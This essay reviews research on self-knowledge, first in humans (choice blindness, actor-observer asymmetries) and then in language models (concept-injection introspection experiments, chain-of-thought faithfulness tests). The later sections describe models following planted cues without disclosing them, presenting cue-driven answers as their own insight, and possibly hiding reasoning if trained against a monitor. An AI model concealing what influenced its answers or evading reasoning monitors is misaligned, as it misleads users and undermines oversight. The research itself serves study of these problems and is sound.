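Trust in the experimenter also plays some role. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have felt freer to complain, or been more willing to trust their memory over what was in front of them. If the second explanation is right, their knowledge of their own choice depended partly on whom they trusted, as Kate's knowledge of her attitude to her mother depended on her therapist.

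People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting an outcome they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that participants did this confidently when they had reached the outcome through an incorrect action, and that it changed their later preferences. They seem to have judged which face they had wanted from what they had meant to do with their hands. That looks like self-interpretation, although the evidence included their own intention.

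### What people cite for themselves and for others

If Ann knew her reasons in a way that nobody else could, we might expect her to talk about them differently from how others do. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007) compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with observers' explanations, using Malle's distinction between reasons and the causal history behind them.

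In one study, students described a recent conflict with a partner, friend or parent, and then explained things that they and the other person had done. Strangers listened to the recordings and explained the same behaviour. For intentional actions, the average numbers of explanations were:

| Type of explanation | Students explaining their own actions | Strangers explaining the same actions |
|---|---|---|
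| Reasons | 1.82 | 1.46 |
| Causal history | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Beliefs, among the reasons | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Desires, among the reasons | 0.90 | 1.05 |

Across nine studies with more than 1,300 people, actors favoured reasons over causal history more than observers did, with a fairly large effect size of 0.69. Actors also favoured beliefs over desires more than observers did, with an effect size of 0.40. An observer can often guess a desire from a movement or from what people generally want, but beliefs tend to be more particular to the person and the occasion.

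None of this measures accuracy. People may cite more reasons for their own actions because they remember them, or because reasons make them look sensible. In another study, strangers asked to make the actor look good gave 1.81 reasons per action, compared with 1.04 for strangers without this instruction. People gave about as many for their own actions (1.79), although the strangers had no special access to the actor's mind. The study had only 29 pairs of actors and observers, but it shows that a long list of reasons is poor evidence of self-knowledge. Malle and colleagues leave open whether actors have privileged access.

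Closeness to the actor had mixed effects. In the conflict study, students explaining the other person's actions cited more beliefs than desires, as they did for their own, while strangers explaining the same actions cited more desires than beliefs. But students cited causal history for the other person about as often as the strangers did.

People also word their own reasons slightly differently from how observers word them. Someone who turned on a sprinkler typically says "because the plants were dry", while an observer is more likely to say "because she *thought* the plants were dry". Transparency would predict this difference, since the person who acted was thinking about the plants.

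### A defence of knowing one's reasons

Keeling (2018), in *Knowing Our Reasons*, extends transparency from beliefs to the reasons behind them. In Keeling's example, someone expects a sunny weekend, a friend asks why, and the person answers that the clouds look fine. The person finds this answer by considering what supports the belief, without examining the belief itself or any past behaviour. Similarly, Ann can find out why she is driving by considering the reasons to drive.

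An onlooker could also ask what there is to be said for driving, but would be guessing which considerations matter to Ann, whereas Ann answers from what she herself finds convincing. Keeling accepts that the underlying mental processing resembles what people use to understand others, and claims only that the person comes to know her reasons in a different way. The view is therefore compatible with much of the evidence for self-interpretation.

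Transparency also fits the experiments surprisingly well. It produces reasons that look good, which is the kind people gave for the stockings and the swapped faces. The method gives Ann a true answer if she acts on whatever she finds convincing, and a false one if something else moved her. So whether people usually know their reasons depends on how often they act on considerations they endorse. The experiments can't show how often that happens, because the researchers looked for cases where something else influenced the choice.

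Davidson's vacuuming example is a harder case. If the woman considers what supports vacuuming early, she will find both her reasons, that she won't have time later and that it will annoy her neighbour, but she won't learn which one she acted on. If she is ashamed of the spiteful reason, she may not see it as a point in favour at all, even if it was the one she acted on.

Another defence can deal with part of this problem. Some philosophers in the tradition of Anscombe's man with the shopping list, including Kieran Setiya, hold that doing something for a reason already involves a belief about why one is doing it. If the woman decides to vacuum *because she will be busy later*, that reason is part of what she decides, so afterwards she only has to remember it, rather than discover it.

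Confabulation doesn't refute this view either. People who picked a pair of stockings may not have chosen it for any particular reason, and P.S.'s speaking hemisphere didn't choose the shovel. The participants with the swapped photographs may have had a reason and forgotten it within seconds. But the defence then covers fewer cases than it seemed to, since many everyday choices are as quick as picking stockings. It also leaves Davidson's worry that the woman could decide to vacuum for the respectable reason while spite actually caused her to do it. She would know what she took her reason to be but be wrong about why she vacuumed.

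Keeling makes the stronger claim that anyone who has a motivating reason is necessarily in a position to know it. P.S. looks like a counterexample. The snow caused him to point at the shovel and also made the shovel a sensible choice, so it seems to have been his reason, yet he was in no position to say so. There are two ways to defend the claim, and neither is absurd, but both have serious drawbacks. One could hold that the reason belonged to his right hemisphere and not to him, or that matching pictures in this way isn't acting for a reason.

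### Better evidence or a different faculty?

Carruthers can accept that Ann's explanation of why she drove to work is usually better than her colleague's. She may have said "far too hot to cycle" to herself at breakfast, pictured the hill on the way to the office, and felt relieved to get into the car. Her colleague's only evidence is the weather and the car. For Carruthers, self-explanation and others-explanation therefore use the same interpretive faculty but different evidence.

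This would explain why Ann can be better informed than her colleague and still make similar mistakes. Inner speech needs interpreting too, since "Far too hot to cycle" might express her reason for driving or be an excuse she was rehearsing because she felt lazy. On this view, an observer can also explain a choice better than the person who made it, for example if the observer knows that people tend to choose the last item in a row.

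If Carruthers is right, Lorini's claim that self-explanation presupposes introspection needs revising. Hearing one's own inner speech is still introspection in a broad sense, because the speech is an inner state that nobody else can hear. But Ann would have to apply theory of mind to what she hears before she had a reason to report. On Nichols and Stich's account, she can look up her beliefs and desires directly, but she still needs theory of mind to connect them with her action. On Keeling's account, she thinks about the heat. None of these three accounts involves her simply observing her reason making her drive.

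The accounts lead to different predictions about a colleague with access to all of Ann's inner speech, images and feelings. Carruthers should expect the colleague to explain her drive about as well as she can, while Nichols and Stich should expect Ann to still detect beliefs and desires that the colleague has to infer. Nobody can run this experiment on people, but researchers can give someone observing a language model access to most of what happens inside it.

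## Can language models detect their own internal states?

Lorini claimed in 2024 that systems built on language models lack introspection altogether. Researchers have since planted patterns in models' internal activations to test whether the models detect them, and have traced the components that produce the answers. Models sometimes detect the patterns. Whether this refutes Lorini depends on what introspection requires, and the proposed definitions conflict even on simple cases.

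### A poem and a temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, applied their loose definition of introspection to two cases. The definition requires only an accurate report of an internal state that helped cause the report. In the first case, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and its account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. Some steps might loosely correspond to real internal processes. "Thinking about" elephants, for example, could be the activation of patterns related to elephants. But the model was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work, so this isn't introspection.

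Their second case concerns a setting called the sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score, and software then picks one at random, favouring high scores. The temperature T controls how strongly it favours them:

> Pr(i) ∝ exp(score of i ÷ T)

Suppose only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The software picks the first word 88% of the time at a temperature T of 0.5, but only 66% of the time at 1.5. High temperatures therefore make the text more varied and sometimes garbled. The model never receives T as an input, but it can reread what it has written. When an older Gemini model did so at a low temperature, it noted that its replies had been consistent and focused, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text, which in turn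 affected the report.

Song and colleagues disagree, because a third party could read the same text and draw the same conclusion just as reliably, with no more computation. They had four OpenAI and Google models write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge their own temperature. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence and others for a crazy one. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and neither kind of judgment beat chance.

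These results also make it doubtful that the temperature case meets Comșa and Shanahan's own definition, which requires an accurate report. However, temperature is an odd state to test because the software applies it after the model has computed its scores. A model could therefore be unable to detect its temperature and still have access to something like a goal.

### Using a state and representing it

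*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, argues that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. Privileged access isn't enough because every computation in a language model uses its activations. When a model judges that a film review is positive, it relies on internal states that nobody reading the review can see, but no one would call this introspection.

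They compare this with reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain and act on descriptions of those values. Like an ordinary program, Rob could use its goal to choose a message without representing the fact that it has this goal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel apply this requirement to claims that models have something like Nichols and Stich's inner monitor. They accept that a model could more easily achieve the kind of self-interpretation Carruthers describes.

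Jack Lindsey of Anthropic uses a similar definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It requires a model's report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and not to rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also have registered the fact about its state before putting it into words. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for this last condition.

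| Case | Did the state help cause the report? | Does the report draw on more than the visible text? | Does the system represent the state as its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot claims to have read its poem aloud | No | No | No |
| A model infers its temperature from its own sentence | Yes, through the sentence | No | Not shown |
| A program prints "my activations were altered" whenever they get too large | Yes | Yes | No |
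| A model reports a concept that a researcher has planted | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

### Planting a thought

The last row describes Lindsey's main experiment, which uses a method called concept injection:

1. The researcher asks a model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a pattern, v, that represents bread.
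2. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that half of the trials will include an injected "thought", then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. As the model processes the question and replies, the researcher adds the pattern to its activations, h, at that layer. A number α sets the strength, so the new activations are h + αv.
4. Another language model grades the reply. To count as a success, the reply must be coherent, report an injected thought, and name the concept. The model must also report the thought before it mentions the word.

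Naming an injected concept is easier than detecting the injection, because adding the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) demonstrates this with two models. The researchers wrote the start of each answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, and left the model to supply the word. The injected word was the top prediction for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93 of 99 in the other, though neither model had to detect anything. By contrast, the pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought".

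At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the standard Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these rates may be out of date.

With a weak injection, the model usually reported nothing. With a very strong one, it talked about the concept instead of answering the question. In one trial with the pattern for "ocean", it wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. In another, it denied detecting a thought, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then changed its answer. Lindsey doesn't count the second trial as a success, because the model could have picked up on the odd word in its own text.

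Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model didn't say yes any more often. It also still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. This makes it less likely that the model claims to detect a thought just so that it can talk about the injected concept, such as bread. The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without, but just two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept.

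Lindsey also tested whether models confuse an injected concept with something they have read. He injected a concept while the model read an ordinary, unrelated sentence, then asked it to name the word it was thinking about or, in a separate trial, to repeat the sentence exactly. Every Claude model tested performed both tasks well above chance, so the injection doesn't simply make the model hallucinate the injected word in the sentence.

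### Did you mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to self-explanation, because the researcher asks the model about something it has apparently done. The model reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind, but the researcher writes the reply for it, a technique called prefilling, using an unrelated word such as "bread". The researcher then asks whether the model meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Claude usually answers, correctly, that it was an accident.

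Opus 4.1 could infer that it hadn't meant to say "bread" by rereading the conversation, where the word doesn't fit, as anyone else could. To test whether its answer relied only on the text, Lindsey injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the original sentence. Opus 4.1 then claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting a different concept did not have this effect, and neither did injecting bread only after the prefilled reply. The visible conversation was the same throughout, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state.

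Lindsey interprets this as the model checking its output against a record of what it had been about to produce, much as Anscombe's shopper compares his basket with his list. A less ambitious explanation is that the injection made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so the word no longer looked out of place. The model would then be judging how well the word fitted a distorted reading of the sentence, without representing any intention. It could still copy out the sentence correctly, but this doesn't rule out a subtler distortion.

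The injected model also made up reasons for having thought of the word, like the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they hadn't chosen. In the model's case, however, the researcher had planted evidence of the choice inside it.

### Succeeding without looking inward

In a different kind of experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict labels computed from its own activations. The model read short descriptions of good and bad actions, and the researchers used its activations to label each description 0 or 1. They then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

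Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel suspected that the model was labelling sentences by their meaning. If the sentences labelled 1 all describe kind actions, a model can label the next one without monitoring its own activations. To test this, they shuffled the original good and bad labels before training the classifier that read the activations. The new labels still reflected a pattern in the activations, but one unrelated to kindness. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

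For another version of the task, they trained simple classifiers on the raw numerical codes for the input words, before any layer of the model had processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the model, both on this task and on one from another study, in which models had to predict how strongly they would favor a known fact when the prompt contradicted it. The classifiers needed only the names in the example, such as "France" and "Rome".

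These controls show that the original successes aren't evidence of introspection, but they don't rule out that the models have access to their activations. A model with such access might still fail to learn an arbitrary pattern from a few examples.

Aoki and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the claim that models can *control* their activations. They had four models repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on a classifier, which used the model's activations to estimate how positive the sentence seemed. Some sessions rewarded positive estimates, some rewarded negative ones, and others gave random scores. Because the words stayed the same, a model could raise its score only by changing its internal state. In the main example, the estimates drifted upwards under all three kinds of feedback. Some differences between conditions were statistically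 significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

### Something is odd, but what?

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text contains no trace of the injection. But a model that reports an injected thought may only have detected that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this by adding "gaslight" trials, in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

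Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, whose activations outside researchers can alter, reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also frequently reported an injected thought in the gaslight trials. Neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart, even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer.

So these models don't recognise injections specifically. But they might still notice that their state is unusual without knowing why, just as you can feel drowsy without knowing whether lunch or a pill caused it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that knowing where a state came from is a different ability from representing the state. The gaslight trials therefore don't show whether the models represent their own states or merely react to something irregular.

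*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models can detect that a concept has been injected without knowing which one. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When they injected at the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injected thought 54% of the time and Llama 32%, and neither model reported one in 30 to 50 trials without an injection. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

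When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. The models' wrong answers tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the content, their mistakes should instead have been related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

Three more experiments separated detection from naming:

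- Before the question, the researchers made the model say the injected word instead of "Ok". This improved naming more than detection, and still produced no false alarms when there was no injection.
- They stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often.
- They counted how many words the model wrote before naming a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones took between about 15 and 43, depending on the layer.

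The model seems to detect that something has happened and then guess what it was. The guess is right mainly when the injection itself has made the right word more likely. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has affected them and then invent a plausible account of what it was.

They also found a stronger tendency to say yes than Lindsey had. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when asked about a different model as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it mostly distinguished itself from the other model, a strong injection led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question at that layer, so it probably does detect some injections. But part of any detection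 rate may reflect a readiness to agree with strange suggestions.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that a model's answers can reflect the content of an injected concept. They injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation and asked about them later. With a helpful prompt, a Qwen model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly would take about 3.2 bits, so the answers removed roughly a third of the uncertainty. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects on which words are likely without the model recognising the injection. Both sides agree that some trace of the concept persists, but they disagree about whether the model uses it in its introspective report.

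### How models notice

Several studies in 2026 looked for the components behind these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) examines Google's Gemma 3 27B and describes a two-stage process. By default, components that the researchers call gates push the model towards answering no. An injected concept activates many other components in earlier layers, each sensitive to certain kinds of change, and together these suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes. When the researchers reset the main gates to the values they would have had without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

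This study has a good argument against the idea that some patterns simply push the model towards "yes". If a pattern did that, its opposite should push the model towards "no". The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one pattern from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23% of these pairs, the model reported an injection both times, so it must have been responding at least partly to the size of the disturbance rather than its direction.

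Detection also seems to depend on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Before this later training, Gemma reported thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. In another model, whose developers released its intermediate versions, reliable detection first appeared when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Training it only to imitate good answers was not enough. None of this training was about introspection.

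Other training may teach models to hide what they could report. Many developers train their models to deny having thoughts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read off the answer that their Qwen model was heading towards at each layer, and found clear signs of detection in the middle layers that weakened near the end. Three studies raised detection rates in different ways:

| Study | What the researchers did | Detection before | Detection after | False alarms after |
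|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues | Removed the activation pattern behind refusals | 10.8% | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible | 0.3% | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher |
| Rivera and Africa | Trained models to detect injections (best of seven) | Not comparable | 95.5% | 0% |

The trained model in the last row, from *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025), also named 71% of concepts it had not seen in training. This shows that a model can learn to report both that a concept was injected and which one. But the training may have created this ability, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models. Although the trained models could detect injections, they were more easily influenced by them than the originals.

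In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task that a model cannot solve just by tending to say yes. The prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. On average, three small models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, and correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without one. Llama did worst when the digits were in a scrambled order, answering correctly in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

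They then traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it gives. They took the first group's output from a trial with an injection at one word and the second group's output from a trial with an injection at another word. The model named the second word 38% to 40% of the time and the first 3% to 5% of the time.

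Zou and colleagues reject the objection that this is "only" anomaly detection. They consider detecting a change in one's own activations to be introspective access if the report depends on the change, doesn't go through visible text, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. They have a point, since the model can locate a disturbance that doesn't change the text. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel could reply that a fire alarm panel also shows which room is on fire. These circuits show how information about the disturbance reaches the answer, but not whether the model represents the disturbance as a fact about itself.

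Injections are also unlike anything that happens in normal use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) partly addresses this worry by reporting that the components that detect anomalies also help a model report signals it has produced itself. But these signals are simple and low-level, and the paper does not claim to show that models have privileged access without extra training.

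### From a state to a reason

Even if a future model could detect and name every injected concept, that would not be enough to establish that the concept of bread in its internal state was why it had said "bread". In the prefill experiment, the researcher typed the word into the model's response. The model's earlier state did contain the concept, and its answer took account of this, but the answer was wrong about why the word was there.

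A concept alone is also not a reason for action, since "bread" could be part of a belief that there is bread in the kitchen, a desire for some, or a plan to change the subject. Even a model that correctly reported a desire would still be like a version of Rob that can read its goals but can't tell which routine sent the message.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of internal patterns that Claude can put into words and reason with. When the pattern for "France" is active, for example, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital or currency. But most of what Claude does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve these patterns. According to Anthropic, Claude still conversed normally when researchers stopped it from using them, though it lost its more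 advanced abilities. Claude may therefore be unable to report causes of its answers that lie outside this set, even if it reports others well.

Researchers can get closer to a model's reasons by checking whether its action and its report about that action have the same source. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines according to weights on five features, such as noise and price. The training data showed which machine was the right choice but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights, which it had not been trained to do.

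| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the secret weights | Correlation of stated weights with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model therefore learned to choose well long before it could accurately report what its choices depended on. To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one, and estimated which components mattered for choosing and for reporting. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both kinds of model. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers suggest that preferences stored at layer 49 come too late for the parts of the model that put information into words. Consistent with this, training only the early layers of a smaller model made its reports more accurate.

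Gregor Samsa's taste in washing machines exists only in the model, so a theory of Samsa's mind could not supply the answer, even though the model appears to be explaining him and not itself. A report that comes from the same stored preferences as the choices is much better evidence about them than one that only sounds plausible.

Still, the model reports a general preference, not its reason for a particular choice. If its reported weights are accurate, it could use them to infer that noise was the deciding factor between two machines, but only by assuming that it had applied those weights on that occasion. Researchers could test whether a model can identify the reason itself by giving it two goals that would each lead to the same answer, arranging for only one of them to produce it, and asking the model why it gave that answer. A model that could identify only its goals would have to guess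 which one produced the answer.

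## Do the reasons a language model states match what produced its answer?

Most people who want a language model's reasons ask it why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning it wrote first, rather than look at its activations. Suppose Ann asks a chatbot whether to take the train or the bus, it recommends the train, and she asks why. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other reply. "The train is faster" is a likely continuation whatever led to the recommendation, because people usually give that reason for taking trains.

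The model's activations from the moment of the recommendation can also influence its explanation, as Lindsey's experiment with the prefilled word showed, but the model need not use them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model's explanation can be plausible yet bear no relationship to the computation behind its decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches what produced the behaviour.

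### Reasoning before an answer, explanation after it

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text to compute its answer, so the text can affect the answer, unlike an explanation that a user requests afterwards.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer doesn't necessarily cause that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes cases in which the model's answer is determined before it writes any reasoning. The reasoning then only justifies a "pre-committed" answer.

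Researchers can test stated reasoning by altering it. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it to see whether the final answer changed. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that the effect varied a lot from task to task. If an inserted mistake changes an answer, the model was using that part of the text. If the answer stays the same, it may have been fixed before the reasoning was written, or the model may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. Neither result shows whether the reasoning left something out.

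### Planting a cue

The most common test looks for omissions:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a cue that points to a wrong option.
3. If the model switches to that option, the researcher concludes that the cue influenced it.
4. A person or another model then checks whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

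Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. For instance, they gave models example questions in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or they attributed an answer to an authority. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of cue to two models trained to reason at length. According to Young, the models often left out cues that had changed their answers. Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting cues used them more but still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

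Reasoning models do better than older ones, however. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with a DeepSeek model that had no such training, and found a large difference. Young then tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions. These are some of the rates at which models acknowledged a cue that had changed their answer:

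| Model | Chen and colleagues | Chua and Evans | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | | |
| DeepSeek, without reasoning training | | 7% | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 59% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | | | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | | | 85% |
| QwQ-32B | | | 56% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | | | 40% |

The three rates for DeepSeek-R1 differ widely, so no single rate measures the model's faithfulness in general. Young's cues were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', the judges applied different standards, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the studies. Rates also varied with the kind of cue. Young's models acknowledged 79% of the cues presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 54% of those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 36% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

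The measured rate also depends on the method of judging. When Young used keywords first and a panel of three models for the unclear cases, the rate for the professor cue rose from 54% to 97%. This increase is presumably due in part to the difference between naming the professor and relying on the professor's opinion.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the cue. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But the prompt asked models only to choose one option, so a model might leave the cue out of its final answer because it wasn't asked for reasons. Either way, someone who read only the final answers would usually not have learned about the cue.

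The test can provide good evidence that a model's explanation of a single answer is incomplete. If the model reliably picks B without the cue and C with it, an explanation that doesn't mention the cue omits something that affected the answer. Showing that the change is reliable takes repeated runs, because a model whose answers vary will sometimes pick the planted option by chance, and Young ran each version of a question only once. The test can't show that an explanation is complete, since a model that mentions the cue may still misdescribe everything else that influenced its answer.

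### Is leaving out a cue unfaithful?

Suppose the professor's opinion makes option C seem more likely to a model. The model then looks for arguments for C, finds some, and chooses C because of them. Its explanation includes these arguments but not the professor's opinion. In Malle's terms, the explanation might state the model's reasons correctly but leave out their causal history, much as Ann could correctly say she drove because of the heat without mentioning the car advert.

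Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make a related objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that the cue test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since a model's computation is spread over a great many numbers and any short text about it has to leave things out. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the cue test counted as faithful on other tests. Models also mentioned cues much more often when they were allowed more computation for their answers, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Some cues that models never mentioned still changed the answer through the written reasoning.

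This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but Ann would be right to feel misled if the omitted cue were an advertiser's instruction to recommend the train. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a position both sides could probably accept, which is that developers should keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring but not treat it as a sufficient explanation without further checks.

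A model can also mention a cue without giving it as a reason. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore checked whether the reasoning states that the model has decided to tailor its answer to the user's preference. In one scenario, the question is about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learns the user's politics from either a summary or raw material such as emails, placed either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as the output of an inbox search.

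All 15 models stated the decision more often when the preference was in the user's message than when a tool returned it. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. All of them also stated it more often when they had a summary than when they had to infer the preference. Misunderstanding the raw material doesn't seem to explain this, since each of the 11 models tested on that point could identify the preference more than 80% of the time. An assistant may therefore be less likely to tell Ann that it has adapted its advice to her if it learned about her from her email than if she told it about herself.

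These results are weaker evidence about individual answers. Each preference had only two sides, so some answers will have matched the user's side by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding questions on which the model already took a firm position without the cue.

### Cues that take work to follow

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a model has to write down the steps to work out what a cue means, it can't follow the cue without leaving a trace. They tested this only on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026).

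Their simple cue gave the planted answer in a label next to the question. A complex cue gave it as a sum, such as (X + D) mod 4. With the letters numbered from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3, which add up to 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. Each model saw only questions it could usually answer correctly.

All eleven models followed simple cues more often than chance, and many did so without acknowledging it. GPT-5.5 was the worst. It chose the planted answer without acknowledging the cue 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when there was no cue. With complex cues, this gap fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most other models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex cues fairly often, but it nearly always showed its working.

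Written reasoning is most trustworthy when it contains a calculation the model can't do silently. If the matching answer follows, the text almost certainly helped to produce it. The text still may not explain why the model followed the cue instead of ignoring it. The experiment also can't show why models followed complex cues less often. They may have been unable to decode the cues silently, or writing out the steps may have made them less likely to follow them.

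Models also differ in what they can calculate without writing out the steps. When the cue required finding the remainder of a large product, writing out the steps improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A calculation that one model has to write down can therefore be missing from another's stated reasoning. Even so, models often showed their working when they didn't need to. The rate at which they followed a complex cue without mentioning it was at most 30% for every combination of model and cue type. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this habit of showing working comes from training, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

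Training can affect how a model deals with a cue it has noticed. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. After training on examples of good answers, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the label pointed to a different one, and openly switched to the labelled answer. One reply included "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed the cue 15% of the time, down from 19%. But when it did, it more often found an argument for the planted answer and presented that argument as its own insight. The rate of concealment rose from 43% to 57%. These figures come from one family of models and one set of questions.

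### When models stop following the cues

The cue test works only on answers that the cue has changed. As models get better at ignoring planted answers, the test has fewer changed answers to examine, and Anthropic has said that such tests no longer work on some of its models for this reason. If a model follows the cue on only three of 60 questions, one more explanation that mentions the cue raises the mention rate by 33 percentage points.

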